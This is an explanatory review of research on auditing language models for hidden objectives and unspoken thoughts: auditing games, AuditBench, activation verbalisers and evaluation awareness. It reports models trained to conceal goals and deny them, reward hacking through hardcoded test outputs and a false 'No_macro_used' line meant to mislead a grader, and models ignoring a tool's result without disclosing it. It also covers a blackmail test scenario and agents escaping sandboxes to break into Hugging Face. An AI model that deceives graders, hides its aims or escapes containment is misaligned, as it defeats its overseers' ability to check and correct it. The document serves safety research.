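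Lek and colleagues compared descriptions of closely related texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They asked a separate model who lent the book and measured how much more probable the right answer was with the right description than with the other one. A description that mentioned only the lending of a book would make no difference. After the warm start, the right answer was typically about two to three times as probable with the right description. A few hundred steps of reinforcement learning raised this to between about three and eleven times. The descriptions therefore carry details of the particular text, even though they also contain confabulations. But because the two texts are different, this test can't rule out text inversion, whereas the experiment with pizza and sushi could.

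If a verbaliser fails such a test but a probe finds the difference in the same activations, the verbaliser has missed something that was there. If the verbaliser passes, its description depends on the target's state, but the target may not be using the information. An edit like the one from "rabbit" to "mouse" can test whether it is, one claim at a time.

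## Can outside readers find what a model was trained to hide?

The pizza and sushi experiment would work because the researchers would know the right answer, having put each fact into the model themselves. Auditing games apply the same idea to secrets. One group of researchers trains a behaviour or a piece of knowledge into a model, usually along with a tendency to deny it. Investigators who don't know the secret then examine the model and report what they think it is hiding.

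Researchers call a model built for this purpose a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people. It provides ground truth, an independently known answer that researchers can use to check a reading. In an auditing game, the organisers can compare an investigator's report with the secret they chose. There is no known answer to compare with when an investigator reports that an ordinary commercial model privately believes it is being tested.

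An investigator might win by reading activations, searching the training data, or talking to the model until its behaviour reveals the secret. Searching the training data doesn't rely on the model's honesty, but it doesn't involve reading the model's internals either. A win rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of evidence produced the wins.

### The search for a hidden objective

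Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described an influential game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). The game's secret concerned reward models, networks that score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human judges. Developers train the chatbot to get high scores, so it may learn to exploit mistakes in the scoring.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain how the target, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, got its objective. It first trained on invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking recipes with chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. An investigator who notices that the model favors chocolate in recipes has found only an effect of the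 hidden objective, which is to do whatever the model believes reward models will score highly.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that searched for this objective found it. The teams used several techniques, including sparse autoencoders. But according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, earlier successes at this task relied crucially on access to the training data. Finding the fictional study among the training documents gives good evidence of what the model learned, regardless of the model's answers about itself, but it doesn't require examining any activations.

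People can play the same game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore gave the game to an automated investigator in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. The investigator, a language model that could chat with the target, analyse data and use interpretability tools, won 42% of the time.

The training data also seems to have mattered when the investigator used an interpretability tool. Bricken's team found that the investigator could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the target model, but failed with one whose training data left out the documents about the fictional study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder may have worked as a complicated search engine for incriminating text. This is plausible, since the passages used to name a feature could come straight from the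 fictional study.

### Winning without the training data

To test whether an investigator could succeed without those documents, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder on generic text only. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator because it had no knowledge of the original game. It could always talk to the target, and the team varied which other tools it had.

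Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the investigator found the hidden motive between 12% and 15% of the time when it had the natural language autoencoder but no training data. Without the autoencoder, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. These rates aren't comparable with the earlier 42%, because the investigator and its setup were different.

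In a typical success, the investigator asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and ran the autoencoder on the activations from the response. Some of its descriptions called the chocolate an instance of "known reward model biases". The investigator could therefore see the behaviour in the target's output, but learned the reason for it from the descriptions. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea of a reward model's biases. The descriptions didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the investigator found.

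This is the best evidence from the hidden-objective game that activations can reveal a secret, but the verbaliser is a copy of the target, so some of its output may have come from its own training rather than from the activations. It sometimes named the fictional study even on generic prompts, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that training the autoencoder drew out what the target had learned. Running the same verbaliser on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help to show where the words came from, because if it still wrote about biased reward models, the activations would not be the source.

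The investigators also had help they wouldn't have with an unknown secret. They read a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. The output of an autoencoder trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

The scoring also required some judgement. To win, a report had to show that the target knew of its biases as a documented phenomenon. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues thought the rules from the earlier game gave too little credit for evidence from the model's internals, so they added a clause about it. They tuned the new rules against 22 reports that two of them had graded by hand, then kept them fixed for all the runs. The change seems reasonable, but it was likely to help the tool they were testing.

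When the investigator could search only the documents from the first stage of training, it often searched for "reward model" and found the fictional study almost immediately. The autoencoder gave no benefit in this condition. When the investigator could search the data from every stage, it did worse because it mostly looked in the later stages, where it expected to find the cause. In that condition, the autoencoder helped. An auditor who has the right documents and knows where to look may not need activations.

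### Secret words

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, to play a game based on Taboo, in which a player describes a word without saying it. Each version gave hints about a different word. The word never appeared in that model's training conversations or prompts, so the model had to infer it from examples of hints, and searching the training data for the word would not have found it.

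The team compared several ways to recover the word. They asked for it directly and with more devious questions. They tried prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret word is", and letting the model finish. They showed the hints to another model and asked it to guess. They also applied the logit lens and a sparse autoencoder to the activations at layer 32, ignoring any word that the model had written. Each method had ten attempts per model.

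| Method | Models for which at least one attempt found the word |
|---|---|
| Direct questions | 0% |
| Devious questions | 17.5% |
| Prefilling before the game | 15% |
| Prefilling after three turns of the game | 70% |
| Another model guessing from the hints | 95% |
| Logit lens, one guess per attempt | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, one guess per attempt | 35% |
| Logit lens, five guesses per attempt | 75% |
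| Sparse autoencoder, five guesses per attempt | 55% |

The internal methods beat questioning, and their success came from the activations, since the lens could return only words missing from the output. But the model that read the hints did better still. The researchers give that result little weight because a Taboo player is supposed to reveal the word gradually, whereas a model with a hidden goal wouldn't be trying to help anyone guess it.

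The higher figures for the lens also depend on someone recognising the right answer among up to 50 candidates, since it makes five guesses in each of ten attempts. If an investigator instead took one guess per attempt and chose the most frequent, the lens would be right for 25% of the models, compared with 80% for the model that read the hints.

### Secrets that the answer doesn't give away

Later in 2025, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues published a larger study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, which added secrets that are harder to guess from the output. They again trained Taboo models, along with two other kinds. One follows an encoded instruction in the prompt, such as to reply in Polish, but won't reveal the instruction. The other gives advice suited to a user of a particular gender while denying that it knows the gender.

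The investigator was a smaller language model that was given one exchange at a time and told what kind of secret to look for. For the gender models, it only had to choose between male and female, so random guessing would be right half the time.

With ordinary prompts, where the answer may contain clues, adding information from the logit lens or a sparse autoencoder raised the investigator's success in most settings. The researchers then applied the same tools to the original models, before they had learned any secrets. This didn't help, except on some instructions that the original model could already decode. The improvement therefore came from information in the secret-keeping models' activations, rather than from the investigator simply having more to read.

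Direct questions are harder, because the model usually refuses to answer and a refusal contains no clue. Information from the activations still helped reveal the encoded instructions and the user's gender. Prefilling did better, with success rates above 90% for both, but hardly anything worked on the Taboo models.

According to the researchers, the internal results were weaker because a model can refuse to name its secret without retrieving it. The word "gold" may be stored in the weights, in the sense that the model would give good hints about it, but be absent from the activations during a refusal. An activation reader can find only what the model is representing at that moment, so the choice of prompt matters even when nobody trusts the reply.

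Prefilling bypasses the model's usual denial, but it still relies on the model's statements. The researchers could verify the completions only because they had chosen the secrets.

### AuditBench

The games so far cover only a few kinds of secret. To compare tools more widely, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 behaviours. The behaviours range from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. For each behaviour, two models learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it. The models in each pair then received different kinds of training against confessing, one more effective than the other.

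The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one further tool. None of the tools searched the training data. The investigator made ten predictions after each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

With chat alone, the investigator won 35.5% of the time. Flattery, for example, shows up in ordinary answers, so the investigator could find it without a confession. The three best tools also worked only with the target's outputs. They each used an extra model to write varied inputs for the target, and raised the win rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%.

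The best of them asked the target to continue plain text. It succeeded 86.6% of the time on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues note that this fits the format of the training. The target may have been writing text like its training documents, which would make the tool an indirect way to get at the training data.

Five tools used the model's internals: the logit lens, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and two forms of steering. They helped mainly with this same group of models, raising the average win rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference for models that had learned from conversations and then received the weaker training against confessing. They lowered the win rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points on average for models with the stronger training.

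A tool can mislead the investigator and make the investigation worse. One steering tool added a direction meant to make the target more honest, and the overall win rate fell to 22.3%. The steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator spent its time on these false leads.

Some internal tools did help the investigator find behaviours that chat missed. In an easier version of a model that was sceptical about AI regulation, the investigator found the scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle. But it found the scepticism in 15 runs with two of the tools that used only outputs. Another model gave nothing but positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally, and none of the internal tools helped to expose this. The investigator exposed it by having the model write the user's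 side of the conversation, then following up when the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

Win rates can be low even when the activations contain the evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might have connected those features to the cheating.

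Conversation isn't always enough either. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game by Jordan Taylor and colleagues in which investigators who had access only to models' inputs and outputs could not identify the models that deliberately underperformed on tests. In AuditBench, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points on the hardest group of models, which had been trained on conversations and had the stronger training against confessing.

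The AuditBench scores don't count false alarms. An investigator that makes nine baseless accusations and one correct one gets full marks, although nobody could act on such a list without already knowing which accusation was correct. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested for false alarms by auditing two harmless models alongside three that sabotaged Anthropic's work. A person working with an automated agent identified all three and flagged neither of the harmless ones. But five models is a small sample, and the three that sabotaged work hadn't been trained to conceal it.

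### Are implanted secrets too easy to find?

The main objection to auditing games is that the way researchers implant a secret may leave unusually clear traces. They typically fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further, on a small set of examples that all concern the secret. A model that developed a hidden goal during normal training would have learned it from a huge and varied body of data.

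Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. They ran the original model and the fine-tuned one on the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text, which had nothing to do with the secret. For each of the first five tokens they computed

δ = E[ h′ − h ]

where h is the original model's activation at a middle layer, h′ is the fine-tuned model's activation for the same token, and the average is over all the texts. Suppose that fine-tuning on recipes changes one activation by (1, 0, 2) and another by (−1, 0, 2). The average is (0, 0, 2). The changes that depend on the text cancel out, and what remains is a shift that the model applies to everything.

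The researchers translated δ into words with Patchscopes and the logit lens, and added it to the model's activations to steer it. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. When they steered it with δ and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response mentioned a "cozy cat coffee". An automated investigator with access to such results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as one that could only question the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

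Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting causes the shift. Since every training example involves the same subject, the model can learn to favor that subject all the time. When they removed the shift, the fine-tuned models got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data and better at predicting unrelated text. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the shift, though in some cases the model then learned less of what the researchers intended. A tool that finds such a shift is reading the activations, but it is detecting a side effect of how the researchers trained the model.

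This problem affected one of the studies above. For an earlier draft of *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński and colleagues trained the Taboo and gender models without unrelated conversations, and the internal methods were unrealistically effective on the Taboo models. For the final version, they added ten unrelated examples for each one about the secret. The original Taboo study trained its models only on the game, so its success rates for the logit lens and the sparse autoencoder may also be too high.

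Training choices other than mixing in other data also affect how easily tools can find what a model has learned. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 models, each with about a billion weights, to have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines in any military context. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Differences in how easily a tool found the quirk would then not simply reflect how often the models showed it.

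The team tried activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, and in most cases the easiest version of a quirk was still much easier to read than the hardest. No training method consistently produced the easiest models to read across quirks, tools and base models. But the most realistic method, which worked the quirk into the data that the model's developers had originally used for a late stage of its training, often produced models that were harder to read than those fine-tuned afterwards. A further 96 models learned their quirks from the answers of a model that already had them or was imitating them, and these were generally much harder still.

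These were small models with trivial quirks, so the size of the effect may not carry over to large models trained to hide something serious. The result still undermines any claim that a tool "finds hidden behaviours" if the evidence comes from models trained with only one method, because the same tool might have scored very differently on the same behaviour with another method.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, suggest another reason why games may be too easy. An implanted secret often shows up as a concept that is out of place in the conversation. To find a Taboo model's word, an investigator can look at the concepts active when the model is about to reply and pick out any that the conversation doesn't mention. The cause of a naturally arising behaviour is more likely to be in the prompt, where it doesn't stand out, and the team found that the same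 kinds of tools did not help explain such behaviours.

### Replies to the objection

The objection doesn't account for every success. The internal methods still helped to reveal the user's gender after Cywiński and colleagues diluted the training data, and they didn't help when applied to the original model. The model with the hidden objective also had more varied training than most model organisms. Its first stage included invented documents, and two other kinds of training followed. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that looking for out-of-place concepts works on that model too. For example, a description that mentions reward models in the middle of an omelette recipe is obviously out of place.

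Some real secrets might also be out of place. If a model nobody had tampered with thought about how to please its graders while writing a recipe, that thought would be just as unrelated to the prompt. The argument from out-of-place concepts is therefore a stronger objection to using games to predict how well tools explain everyday mistakes than to using them to predict how well tools find hidden goals. But a naturally acquired goal might still be less concentrated than an implanted one, or harder to put into words.

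Implanted secrets could also be harder to find than natural ones in some respects. AuditBench trained its models not to confess, because many of them readily admitted to their behaviour without that training. A model that acquired a bad habit by accident might have no such training and might describe the habit when asked.

Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that researchers should test their tools on models trained in many different ways, because nobody knows which kind of training best matches the difficulty of auditing future models. This would also make a tool's failures more informative. If implanted secrets are easier to read than natural ones, a tool that misses them probably has little chance of finding natural ones, though success on implanted secrets wouldn't guarantee success on natural ones.

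## What have readings shown about models in real use?

Outside auditing games, developers have no planted answer to check a reading against, so they need other evidence that the reading is right. Anthropic faced this problem when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. One of its tools was a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words.

### Replies in the wrong language

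Early training versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or other languages. In one conversation that switched to Russian, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly included the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. The descriptions referred to Russian even before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still replied in Russian when the team replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

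The team then counted mentions of languages in the descriptions of five conversations, each of which had switched to a different language. Mentions of the language of the reply appeared well before the model wrote any of it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. A verbaliser that mentioned foreign languages at random would not have produced this pattern.

Because the idea persisted with so little to support it, the researchers suspected a fault in the training data. If someone had translated prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, the model would have learned to guess a user's "real" language from faint clues and reply in it. The researchers later found training examples of this kind.

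These examples are strong evidence because anyone with access to the data can inspect them without trusting the autoencoder. But they support the explanation of the behaviour more than they support the descriptions, since an investigator might have thought of the same explanation without reading any activations. Karvonen and colleagues tested this in *Would This Change Your Answer?* They described the behaviour, but not its cause, to two Claude models that had finished training before the autoencoder paper came out. Opus 4.1 named the faulty data as its first guess in nine of ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in three of ten. The models also did well on three other cases from the autoencoder paper.

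Someone still has to choose which guess to pursue, and the early references to Russian gave the team a reason to pursue this one.

### Checking one tool against another

Anthropic's automated tests also showed that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored surprising results from its tools. In one case, the model had to use a code tool to solve an arithmetic problem. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and then relied on that answer.

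Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributes to a particular output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the question. The model's answer drew on both this earlier result and the tool's result, but more heavily on the earlier one. The two methods work differently, so their agreement makes it less likely that either was wrong.

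The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The team concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy at that point and hadn't planned to deceive anyone. That may be right, but the conclusion is based on when certain words appeared in descriptions that often contain confabulations. The attribution graph supported the account of the arithmetic but not this conclusion.

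### Did the model suspect a test?

A safety test is most useful if the model behaves as it would in ordinary use. A model may behave differently if it represents that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Developers can miss this because they mostly detect it only when the model writes that it may be in a test.

One of Anthropic's tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle. The model is given access to a simulated company's information, which shows that Kyle is going to shut the model down and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the autoencoder's descriptions included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

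Nobody can check directly what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should make it more or less confident that it was in a test, and predicted which way the readings would move. For each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses, used the autoencoder to describe the activations at those tokens, and had a grading model look for references to a test in the descriptions. A single reference was enough to flag the transcript, so even if only one description in a thousand mentioned a test for no good reason, the method would flag about 5% of transcripts by mistake.

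To check how often the method flagged ordinary use, the researchers ran it on 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, a programming tool. It flagged two, both conversations about designing tests. They also ran it on 16 sets of tests, and in ten of them it flagged more than 5% of transcripts. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. But with only 50 ordinary transcripts, the true rate for ordinary use could plausibly be as high as 14%, so a rate just above 5% is weak evidence that the method flags a set of tests more often than ordinary use.

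The team also steered the model using a direction for being in a test, which they computed by subtracting its activations for a neutral prompt from those for a similar prompt stating that the model was being tested. Adding this direction raised the readings on all six sets of tests they tried, and subtracting it lowered them.

Finally, the researchers had Claude rewrite the prompts from eleven sets of tests to look more like real requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to identify it. The readings fell or stayed the same in all eleven sets, though several differences were small enough to be due to chance.

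### What these checks cannot exclude

The readings changed as predicted each time, but there are other possible explanations. Rewriting the chemistry question changes the text as well as what the model might conclude from it. If the verbaliser recovered the wording from the activations and recognised the format of a well-known benchmark, it would mention a test more often for the original question, whatever the model believed. Some descriptions included a benchmark's name. Even if the model itself recognised the format, it might not believe that someone was testing it, just as a student practising on old exam papers recognises the format without thinking she is sitting the exam.

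Steering is less open to this objection because the prompts stay the same. But if researchers add a direction for being in a test and the verbaliser then mentions tests, this mainly shows that the verbaliser can detect the direction. Subtracting the direction is more informative because the readings fell below their natural level, so they probably depended on something the model already represented.

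The readings also don't measure how confident the model was. In the blackmail test, the autoencoder method flagged fewer transcripts than could be flagged from the model's own writing. The responses were thousands of tokens long, and the 50 randomly chosen tokens apparently tended to miss the short passage in which the model voiced its suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that even the descriptions of tokens right next to such a passage didn't mention a test. A low reading is therefore weak evidence that a model suspects nothing.

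Asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test would instead produce a self-report, and the question could lead the model to notice clues it had missed at the time.

### Suppressing the representation of a test

These readings don't show whether suspecting a test changed what Opus 4.6 did. Anthropic had tested this in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and published the results in September 2025 in that model's system card, the report that accompanies a new model. According to the summary in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), Sonnet 4.5 never took the misaligned action in 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but it said it suspected a test in more than 80% of them.

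The researchers then looked for directions in the activations that might represent this suspicion. They found some by comparing a sentence that called the scenario fictional with one that called it real. When they steered the model away from these directions, it mentioned tests less often. With some of the directions, it also took the misaligned action in up to 8% or 9% of cases, although the rate stayed between 0% and 5% in most settings. Steering along random directions had neither effect.

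The main result doesn't depend on the model's honesty, because the researchers counted its actions. The comparison with random directions also makes it unlikely that the model misbehaved only because steering had damaged it. But a direction that separates fiction from reality could represent more than the suspicion of being tested, so the experiment doesn't show exactly what the researchers suppressed.

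According to Henry, Anthropic thinks that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles and that the model wasn't scheming. Even at its worst, the steered model misbehaved no more often than its predecessor, which did so about 11% of the time. But if Anthropic is right, the original score of zero was still too low an estimate of misbehaviour in ordinary use, where the model might face the same temptation without the reminder.

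### Later models

Anthropic has since looked for other unspoken thoughts in its models, including during its audit of Claude Mythos Preview. In one case, the model had to complete a task without using macros (short names that stand for longer pieces of code). It used one anyway and added a line that read "No_macro_used=True", which anyone reading the code could see was false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the autoencoder's descriptions called this line a trick to mislead whoever was grading the task, though the model's output contained no such reasoning.

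In its system cards for Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic also uses interpretability tools to look for states that nobody can verify directly, including negative emotions that a model doesn't express. Karvonen and colleagues note that most of these examples come with caveats about how far to trust the tools.

### A test with answers that researchers can check

Because of this uncertainty, Karvonen and colleagues built an automated pipeline to find behaviour that nobody had planted but whose causes they could still test. The target model first answers each of 4,714 prompts, mostly taken from real conversations between people and chatbots, 30 times. An investigator, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour. It then edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers and measures how often the behaviour occurs. It usually runs 10 to 15 of these experiments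 before proposing an explanation, and the researchers keep only explanations that a separate judge considers well supported.

One investigation examined a mistake by Gemma 3 27B. The prompt contained a function called randomNum(max, min), which picks a random whole number below max and adds min to it. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers, for example as 2 to 9. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers, so the original names had apparently caused the mistake.

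The researchers turned each investigation into up to two true and two false claims. Each claim is that a particular edit to the prompt will change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if the change was at most 15. The researchers discarded claims that fell in between. Renaming the inputs changed the rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit is true. The false claims are about edits that the investigator had thought worth testing, so they aren't obviously wrong.

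The researchers removed claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once and results that didn't recur, which left 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about Qwen3 8B, a smaller open model. The labels come from counting what the models did, so they don't depend on the models' self-reports.

Another language model, the predictor, read the conversation and estimated how likely each claim was to be true. In some conditions, it could also use one of three tools up to five times. An activation oracle answered its questions about a chosen part of the conversation. A natural language autoencoder described up to 32 activations at a time. A sparse autoencoder listed the 15 strongest features at each of up to 32 tokens.

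The table gives the AUROC on the claims about Gemma, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two clearly lowered Gemini's. The tools didn't help Opus 4.8 with the claims about Qwen either. Neither allowing more queries or more tokens per query nor having Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve each tool's prompts and settings made a difference.

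### Why the tools didn't help

The predictors did use the tools' output. In one case, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The predictor had to judge a claim that adding a requirement to "respond to user questions in natural language" would change this recommendation. The autoencoder's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from models that don't, so the predictor correctly inferred that the added requirement wouldn't help.

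In another case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch but didn't name a channel. Gemma looked up "xqc", a channel name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool described in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default setting wouldn't matter. The predictor had answered correctly when given only the conversation.

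On the claims about Gemma, the autoencoder raised the predictor's accuracy from 74% to 81% when the edit had no effect, but lowered it from 73% to 63% when the edit changed the behaviour. Gains and losses of this kind roughly cancelled out.

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that an edit would change and the behaviour, but almost never described one as the cause of the other. Karvonen and colleagues checked the autoencoder's descriptions for 479 claims in which the edit had changed the behaviour, and found an explicit statement of the cause for only three (0.6%). Searching the descriptions of every token in the conversations raised the figure to only 1.2%, so the low rate wasn't just due to where the predictor had searched. Looser clues were more common, but they mostly repeated information the predictor already had from the conversation.

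The study may have understated what the tools can do. The predictors could read activations but couldn't change them, because steering or patching would come close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict. This rule excluded some of the strongest methods for finding causes. It is also unclear how much better any predictor could have done, since some results may be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

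### Why the auditing games turned out differently

The same kinds of tools did help in several auditing games. An implanted secret often appears as a concept that doesn't fit the conversation, whereas the causes in this study were ordinary parts of the prompt.

In a game, the conversation may not contain the secret, so a tool that extracts it from the activations gives the investigator new information. In this study, by contrast, the labels come from editing prompts, so the text the predictor reads already contains what it has to judge. The study therefore doesn't test whether tools can find a cause outside the prompt, such as the faulty training data behind the Russian replies.

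Karvonen and colleagues treat their result mainly as negative evidence about harder cases, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested caused a model to behave well. The tools rarely stated causes but usually mentioned the relevant concepts, so the result counts against relying on a description alone for such causal questions, and counts less against using one to find out whether the suspicion was there. The researchers in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment went further by changing the activations and counting what the model did.

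### The Hugging Face investigation

The most serious incident of 2026 was a chance to use these tools outside a research project. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environments during cybersecurity tests and broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents communicated with one another and about 700 of them joined the attack.

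Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' unedited chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. OpenAI let METR publish only thirty verbatim excerpts from the chains of thought. The LessWrong post *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* points out that OpenAI's own report has almost none.

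The agents' writing was useful evidence. For example, METR used it to conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. But any conclusion about motives drawn from the transcripts depends on how well the agents' written reasoning reflected their actual reasons.

The three researchers had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents involved. The investigation therefore relied partly on a copy of a model being studied, although this copy read text instead of activations. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about. The researchers didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the AI analysis "very credulous" in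 the Indian Express article *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

There is no public evidence that anyone read the models' activations. Henry searched METR's and OpenAI's reports and found no mention of activations or interpretability. Someone at OpenAI may have tried, but most of the agents ran on an internal research model that METR's investigators couldn't query, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either.

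With access to that model's weights, researchers could have run the saved transcripts through it again and recorded the activations. Natural language autoencoders would have been too slow for the whole collection, since they write about 500 tokens for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Probes need much less compute, and researchers could have used them to search for particular concepts, such as the attack being forbidden. But finding that the agents represented the attack as forbidden wouldn't have explained why they went ahead.

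OpenAI's plan to prevent another incident includes more chain-of-thought monitoring. According to Henry, OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but the system wasn't running at the time. If the estimate is right, OpenAI could have detected this attack without reading activations.

Finding out why the incident happened is harder. Soon after OpenAI disclosed it, METR called for outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR's own investigators could run GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the model that about 95% of the agents used.

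## Do models know things about themselves that outsiders cannot find?

Anyone who can run a model can ask it why it did something. If a model can learn things about itself that observers of its behaviour can't, then people who ignore its answers to avoid relying on its cooperation lose evidence.

### What privileged access would mean

Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for the special way people know their own mental states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives hunger as an example. Other people have to infer your hunger from signs such as your expression or what you say, but you don't.

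The privileged access hypothesis is a similar claim about language models. As Barez and colleagues describe it, a model naturally stores information about its own computation, such as beliefs or plans, in its internal states. If so, the model might be able to report some of this information even when an outside observer could not work it out.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, gave this idea a testable definition. A model knows a fact by introspection if it reports the fact correctly when asked, but a stronger model given the same training data and question does not. "I am GPT-4o" probably doesn't count as introspection even when it is true, because the training data is likely to contain it. "I am bad at three-digit multiplication" could count if the training data contained no feedback on the model's multiplication.

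The outsider in this definition doesn't see the model's activations. A developer who records them all has the same numbers as the model, so the model could only have an advantage in using them. Its later layers have learned to use what its earlier layers compute, while the developer has to work out what the numbers mean.

A self-report can also be accurate without coming from the state it describes. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, call a report faithful if it matches what the model does, and grounded if it arises from the process it describes. For example, a model might accurately say that it is cautious about medical questions, but only because its training text describes AI assistants that way. If later training made the model reckless about medicine, a grounded report would change, but this one would not. *A mechanistic study of language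 model introspection* (2026) uses this difference to test for grounding.

### Predicting one's own answers

Binder's team asked models to predict properties of their own answers. For example, a model had to say, without writing out any reasoning, whether it would continue the sequence "1, 4, 6" with an odd or an even number. The researchers then gave it the sequence in a separate conversation and checked the prediction.

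Before training, models predicted their own behaviour no better than by always guessing the most common answer. Training on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour improved their accuracy, which rose from 32.6% to 49.4% for GPT-4o on kinds of task it hadn't trained on. The researchers then compared Llama 3.1 70B, trained to predict itself, with a copy of GPT-4o trained on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. Llama was 17 percentage points more accurate at predicting its own answers, although GPT-4o was generally the more capable model.

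In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed how a trained model behaved without training it on any descriptions of the new behaviour. The model's predictions about itself then shifted towards the new behaviour. If it had only memorised facts about itself, it would have kept predicting its old behaviour.

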